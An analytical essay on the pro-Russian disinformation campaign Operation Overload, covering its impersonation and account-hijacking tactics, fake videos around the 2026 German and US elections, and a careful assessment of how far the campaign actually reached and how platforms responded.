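Many people active on X had not yet joined Bluesky in early 2025, so their names were free for others to use. *Operation Overload - Matryoshka's Next Layer*, by Fecher, Warren and colleagues at Clemson University (2026), describes how the campaign's operators took advantage of this by setting up accounts in the names of moderately well-known people, from political candidates to university staff. In January and February 2025, before the German election, these accounts promoted right-wing German politics.

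The choice of victims was sensible because few users know whether a particular lecturer has joined Bluesky, while many would notice a second account for a film star. Anyone who searched for the lecturer's name would also find a real person who works as a lecturer.

In spring 2026 the operators began taking over existing accounts instead. Unlike new accounts, these have a history and followers. The operators hijacked hundreds, probably with passwords leaked in earlier data breaches, according to an AFP report in Arab News' *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign*. Atanasova and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that the campaign used hacked or neglected accounts on X. The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* (2026) describes the hacking of real accounts as an apparently novel strategy, though it may have been new only to Bluesky.

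Clemson's researchers linked the hijackings to the Social Design Agency, the Moscow company behind Doppelgänger. The evidence is still indirect and includes similar methods and overlapping distribution networks. One of the campaign's Telegram channels also appears in a leaked presentation by an organisation called "Center S". Documents leaked from the Social Design Agency mention Center S in connection with disinformation work for Russia's presidential administration. France's Viginum and the EU's diplomatic service still describe the campaign only as pro-Russian.

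### The German elections of 2026

The campaign turned to much smaller elections in the summer of 2026. Three German states, Saxony-Anhalt, Mecklenburg-Vorpommern and Berlin, were about to elect parliaments, and Lower Saxony was holding local elections. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Smirnova and Meyer, 2026) documented 141 different videos about these elections between 30 June and 28 August. Smirnova and Meyer work for CeMAS, a German research centre that monitors extremism and disinformation.

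This amounts to about 70 videos a month on German elections alone. The 2025 study recorded slightly less output a month across all countries and formats. The comparison is rough because the two teams collected their material differently, but it suggests that the operators could now give regional politics as much attention as they once gave whole countries.

The videos falsely accused 53 politicians of murder, corruption, fraud, addiction and other things. The politicians belonged to the CDU, the SPD, the Greens, the Left and the FDP. These parties don't include the far-right AfD, which is consistent with what the Clemson team saw on Bluesky a year earlier.

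One of the 53 was probably Eric Stehr, a Left Party candidate in Saxony-Anhalt. Several videos with the branding of the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, ARD and other major German media falsely linked him to a murder. Police confirmed to DW that Stehr was neither a suspect nor under investigation. Such a claim is easy to refute once someone calls the police, but fewer journalists cover a local candidate than a chancellor. DW found more than 180 fake posts on X before the elections.

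Other videos claimed that the CDU was planning to rig the vote, for instance by registering ballots in the names of Nazi soldiers. One cited "evidence" obtained by Lars Wienand, a journalist who covers disinformation for the news site T-Online. Wienand told DW that he had reported nothing of the kind and that his name and image had been misused before. Julia Smirnova of CeMAS said the videos' reach was mostly inauthentic.

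By this time the method was familiar. *An old dog with no new tricks*, an ISD analyst's report on the same elections, describes the same mixture of fabricated and manipulated content as before (Maristany de las Casas, 2026). This description fits the German videos better than the campaign's activity on Bluesky, where Darren Linvill of Clemson thought the operators were "clearly still experimenting". The operators seem to change how they deliver the fakes more often than how they make them.

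### Fake celebrities before the US midterms

Before the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Operation Overload used the same idea as the fake celebrity quotes Gilbert had covered in 2023, but in videos with sound.

At least eight posts, each with two videos, appeared on X on 11 and 12 September, according to The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026). Julia Roberts, Sarah Jessica Parker, Christopher Lloyd and other actors seemed to call Democrats criminals and paedophiles. In most of the videos, the celebrity supposedly could no longer vote for the party after learning something disturbing about it. Every video had CNN's logo and ended with a request to share it.

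Some also attacked individual candidates. One falsely claimed that Roy Cooper, who was running for the Senate in North Carolina, wanted to admit another 12 to 15 million immigrants to keep groceries cheap.

Lautman (2026) explains in *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* that the operators took real footage of the actors, manipulated the sound and added the logo. They had made the police video in essentially the same way a year and a half earlier. The script barely changed from one actor to the next, so each additional video probably took little work.

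Antibot4Navalny gave The Insider links to the original posts and identified the accounts as part of the network. The Insider did not publish the links, to avoid spreading the videos further. This was a reasonable precaution, but it means readers have to trust the group's identification.

Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees, supported the broader claim in October, when they told Politico about a classified report they had received. According to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), the report concluded that Moscow was using AI tools to undermine trust in candidates and in the elections. Intelligence agencies had found no proven attempts to hack voting systems or campaigns. The lawmakers described Russia's activity in general, so their account makes a Russian origin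 for the celebrity videos more plausible but does not confirm who made them.

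## How many people the campaigns reached

An influence operation can produce a lot of content and reach almost nobody. Four measures are easy to confuse: how many items the operators produced, how many views the platforms counted, how much organic engagement there was (views, likes and shares from real people, not from bots or bought accounts), and how many people changed their minds. Researchers can count the items they find, and platforms usually display views. Separating real people from bots takes investigation, and nobody can tell from the posts alone whether a fake changed opinions.

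### Counts of output

Most of the striking figures about Operation Overload measure output. The totals in CheckFirst's summary of the June 2025 study are for fakes, emails, and impersonated people and institutions. Smirnova and Meyer's 2026 figure of 141 German election videos is also a count of items. EU DisinfoLab advertised a webinar with CheckFirst and Reset Tech by saying that the campaign had "hit record numbers on all metrics", but its examples were content creation, impersonation and the number of targets, which can all rise without the campaign reaching more people.

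Before Moldova's election in September 2025, NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in *Russia's Latest Target* that the campaign had impersonated 75 other government and media organisations, including the FBI, Microsoft and the BBC. CheckFirst's total of more than 180 is higher partly because it includes individual people.

A later report, NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*, says Russia's use of this tactic against the West rose 850% in a year, to nine and a half times its earlier level, though a large percentage increase is easier to reach from a small starting number. The figure also isn't specific to Operation Overload. Storm-1516, which invents scandals, began impersonating real news organisations in April 2025 and had used the branding of nine by that December, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine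 isn’t RT—it’s run by a Florida ex-cop* (2025).

### Views and signs of bots

ISD found that only one of the 135 items in its sample from the first quarter of 2025, a video, had spread widely. The others got little attention from real users, and most of their likes and shares came from a large network of bots.

All the engagement on the posts that ISD reviewed came within a single minute, shortly after publication, which showed that bots had produced it. Real users open an app at different times, so their reactions normally arrive over hours or days. The bots also promoted pro-China posts and, like the hired accounts that DFRLab had found in 2024, cryptocurrency.

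For the second quarter, ISD identified about 300 accounts on X, Bluesky and TikTok and again found little organic engagement. This time it saw two bot networks on X, one that made all its reposts within the same minute and another that made one repost a minute for hours. The slower network looks a little more natural, but real people don't repost at such regular intervals.

On TikTok, some accounts had more likes than views, and one post had nearly ten times as many likes as views. People normally watch a video before liking it, so likes should be only a fraction of views. The excess suggests that someone bought likes without buying enough views to match. Results also varied widely between accounts. One posing as a Euronews journalist had nearly 300,000 views, while one posing as a Reuters journalist had no engagement.

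Bluesky may give the best idea of how the material performs without bots promoting it, since ISD detected none there. The posts averaged less than one like each. However, Bluesky is smaller than X and removed most of the posts, so even good propaganda might have done badly.

ISD's analysts looked for organic engagement only among second-quarter posts that were still online, and most of the sample was already gone. If platforms removed the most widely seen posts first, the remaining posts would make the campaign look less successful than it was. ISD's findings also do not cover the campaign's Russian-speaking audience on Telegram.

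Fake engagement is cheap. In a test by NATO StratCom COE, a strategic communications research centre, €252 bought 206,234 views, 200 likes and 17,442 comments. PPC Land's *cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises* puts the price of 156,083 views on X at €10. At that rate, a million views would cost about €64. A high view count is therefore good evidence of an audience only when there is other support, such as replies from real people or shares by well-known accounts.

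Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using an "army of bots" in the autumn of 2026 to raise the view counts of fake posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates, according to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). The inflated numbers may help a post look popular to real users, and may also impress whoever pays for the campaign.

### The USAID video

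The exception in ISD's first-quarter sample was a fake report with the logo of E! News, an American entertainment channel. It claimed that USAID, the US foreign aid agency, had paid Angelina Jolie, Sean Penn, Ben Stiller and other actors millions of dollars to visit Ukraine and make President Zelensky more popular.

According to Oremus and Jiménez, an anonymous right-leaning account with more than 700,000 followers posted the video on X on 5 February 2025, and Elon Musk, who had 220 million followers, reposted it. Darren Linvill said the operators had first placed the video with pro-Russian influencers who had real followers. Contributors to Community Notes, X's system for corrections by users, later pointed out that E! News and Stiller had called it false, but the video was still online three months later.

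The video got more than 4.2 million views. Some may have come from bots or repeat viewers, but Musk's repost gave the video an obvious way to reach many real people, which the campaign's other posts lacked. The view count is less than 2% of Musk's follower count, so even his repost did not reach most of his followers.

The video's topic probably helped it spread. Musk was already attacking USAID, which his Department of Government Efficiency had dismantled, and the video gave him another example of supposed waste. The claim was also fairly modest, and ISD found that subtler claims were harder to dismiss than extravagant lies, such as fake assassination plots, which rarely affected real conversations.

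Joseph Bodnar of ISD thought one success could justify the rest: "If one out of 100 videos gets traction, that's a win". AI strengthens this argument by making the 99 failures easier to produce, but it holds only if more attempts bring more successes. One hit in 135 is too few to estimate a success rate, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 5,000 to one in 25. ISD found no comparable hit in the second quarter. The USAID video's success seems to have depended heavily on one man's repost, which the operators cannot get just by making more videos.

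### Did X remove the posts?

CheckFirst and Reset Tech concluded in June 2025 that X "continues to underperform in enforcement", while Bluesky had acted against most of the accounts involved. A month later, ISD reported that X had removed 73% of the posts in its second-quarter sample, up from 20% in the first quarter. TikTok and Bluesky had each removed more than 90%.

The dates explain much of this apparent conflict. The June study covers material from September 2024 onwards, so most of its period came before ISD's second quarter began in April 2025. If, for example, the operators posted at a steady rate, and X removed 20% of posts from September to March and 73% in April and May, the nine-month average would be about 32%. Researchers looking at the whole period could fairly call this weak, even if X had recently improved.

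Differences between the samples may explain some of the rest. ISD found posts by searching for subjects, countries and organisations that Russian operations often target. CheckFirst and Reset Tech also had the emails the operators sent to newsrooms. X also sometimes deleted posts before ISD's analysts could record them, so its true removal rate in the first quarter was probably above 20%. If the analysts missed more posts in one quarter than in the other, the increase would change too.

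The increase is still hard to dismiss. ISD published its first-quarter findings five weeks after the quarter ended and its second-quarter findings two and a half weeks after, so X probably had more time to remove the first-quarter posts. Yet it removed a much smaller share of them.

The two teams also judged X by different standards. ISD measured the share of posts that disappeared, while CheckFirst and Reset Tech judged X against the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to reduce serious risks to society. X could remove three-quarters of the posts and still break this law, for example by leaving clearly illegal material online.

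X may also be better at catching bots than at acting on other illegal content. ISD suggested that the campaign's manipulation may have been blatant enough to trigger automated moderation. A banned broadcaster's official account would not necessarily trigger it. Science Feedback's *Flagged and Ignored*, a test of how X enforces EU sanctions against Russian-affiliated outlets, describes "a pattern of inaction". At least 16 of the posts tested came from sanctioned outlets' official accounts, which together had over 2.2 million followers.

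*Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year* (Cluley, 2026) reports that X told British MPs it had suspended 800 million accounts in 2024 for manipulation and spam, and that Russia was the most active manipulator. This figure does little to settle how many people the campaigns reached, because it does not show how many fake accounts X missed. In the following quarter, about 80% of the Operation Overload posts that ISD found stayed online.

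The campaign continued on X after the removals. X was still the main platform for the German election videos in the summer of 2026, and the fake celebrities appeared there that September. New accounts are cheap, so the operators can replace the ones that are removed.

### Reach across the operations

Other operations have also struggled to find an audience. Graphika's review found that AI had made production faster and larger while quality stayed low, and that the operations' ability to reach real people "remains limited". Operation Overload's material largely failed to spread beyond its own network. Researchers predicted in 2023 that AI would make influence operations larger and more persuasive, but on this evidence only the increase in size is clear.

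However, Graphika could review only operations that someone had already exposed. Poor grammar, broken text and watermarked portraits make an operation easier to find, so clumsy operations will be overrepresented among known cases. A campaign that used AI well enough to pass for ordinary users might be missing from Graphika's review.

Storm-1516 seems to reach more people than Operation Overload. In November 2025 it built PageSix.now, a copy of the New York Post's gossip section, and used it to claim that Zelensky had bought Bill Cosby's former townhouse for $29 million. According to Euromaidan Press, the story got 19.8 million views across 5,087 posts. Maitland and Lee (2025), writing for NewsGuard, found that the group's false claims often get millions of views.

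These view counts have all the problems described above. At the price PPC Land gives for views on X, someone could buy 19.8 million for less than €1,300. Still, a story that appears in thousands of posts has more chances to reach real users than a video that only bots repost. The posts averaged under 4,000 views each, so the total could have been reached without any one post going viral.

Graphika describes engagement with posts from CopyCop, the network of AI-written news sites, as minimal, but also cites the French agency Viginum's view that the operation had achieved very high visibility. Both assessments may be right, since they use different measures and the sites' invented scandals spread much further than their routine articles.

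### Changed opinions

None of these counts shows whether a fake changed anyone's mind. The PNAS Nexus survey came closest, but it tested articles from DC Weekly, not Operation Overload's fakes.

It is hard to tell how much effect even the USAID video had. Nina Jankowicz of the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, told The Washington Post that the Kremlin and its media allies had been trying to demonise USAID for over a decade. Many of the Americans who shared the video were probably already hostile to the agency, and the government had begun to dismantle it before the video appeared. The video may have strengthened their views or given them something new to repeat, but it is unlikely to have decided the agency's fate.

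The campaign might also do harm without persuading anyone of its claims. Bodnar argued that people who fall for a video with a news outlet's logo are more likely to doubt the outlet's next one, even if it is real. ISD also warned that academics whose voices the operators cloned could face threats or career damage, and that the public might trust police warnings less. These risks are plausible, but ISD did not measure how often they occur.

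### Whether journalists should cover the campaign

In July 2025, ISD advised covering Operation Overload only if it gains notable organic engagement or changes its tactics, or if large datasets reveal patterns that could help platforms and users recognise its content. It argued that regular reports on a campaign with little impact can make it look more powerful, introduce its claims to new people and reduce trust in information generally.

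CheckFirst and Reset Tech give less restrictive advice, which is to explain the wider campaign, though they too warn against reports on isolated fakes. They also want platforms and regulators to act, and publicity can help with that. It can also help victims, who cannot complain about a stolen identity until they know about it.

ISD and CheckFirst would both discourage an article that only debunks one obscure video, and both would allow one based on a large study. They differ over a well-explained article about a campaign that has not found an audience or done anything new, which CheckFirst's advice would permit and ISD's would not.

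The operators' behaviour partly supports ISD's caution, since they send their fakes to fact-checkers and have asked for wide publication. Coverage can also attract their attention. Two weeks after NewsGuard reported on the campaign's false claims about Moldova, it found AI-generated videos that imitated its own reports. But not publishing has drawbacks too. ISD thought platforms' growing awareness of the operation might explain the higher removal rates, and published research may have contributed to that awareness.

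The June 2025 study Gilbert covered meets two of ISD's three conditions. The campaign had gained little organic engagement apart from the USAID video, but it had just moved to TikTok and was using AI more. The study also contained enough fakes and emails to reveal patterns. It easily meets CheckFirst's test because it covers the whole campaign.

ISD published its advice on 17 July, after Gilbert's article, so he could not have taken it into account. That spring, ISD's position had been more open to publicity. In May it encouraged researchers to raise awareness of particularly impactful or malicious posts, and it gave The Washington Post its first-quarter findings before releasing them.
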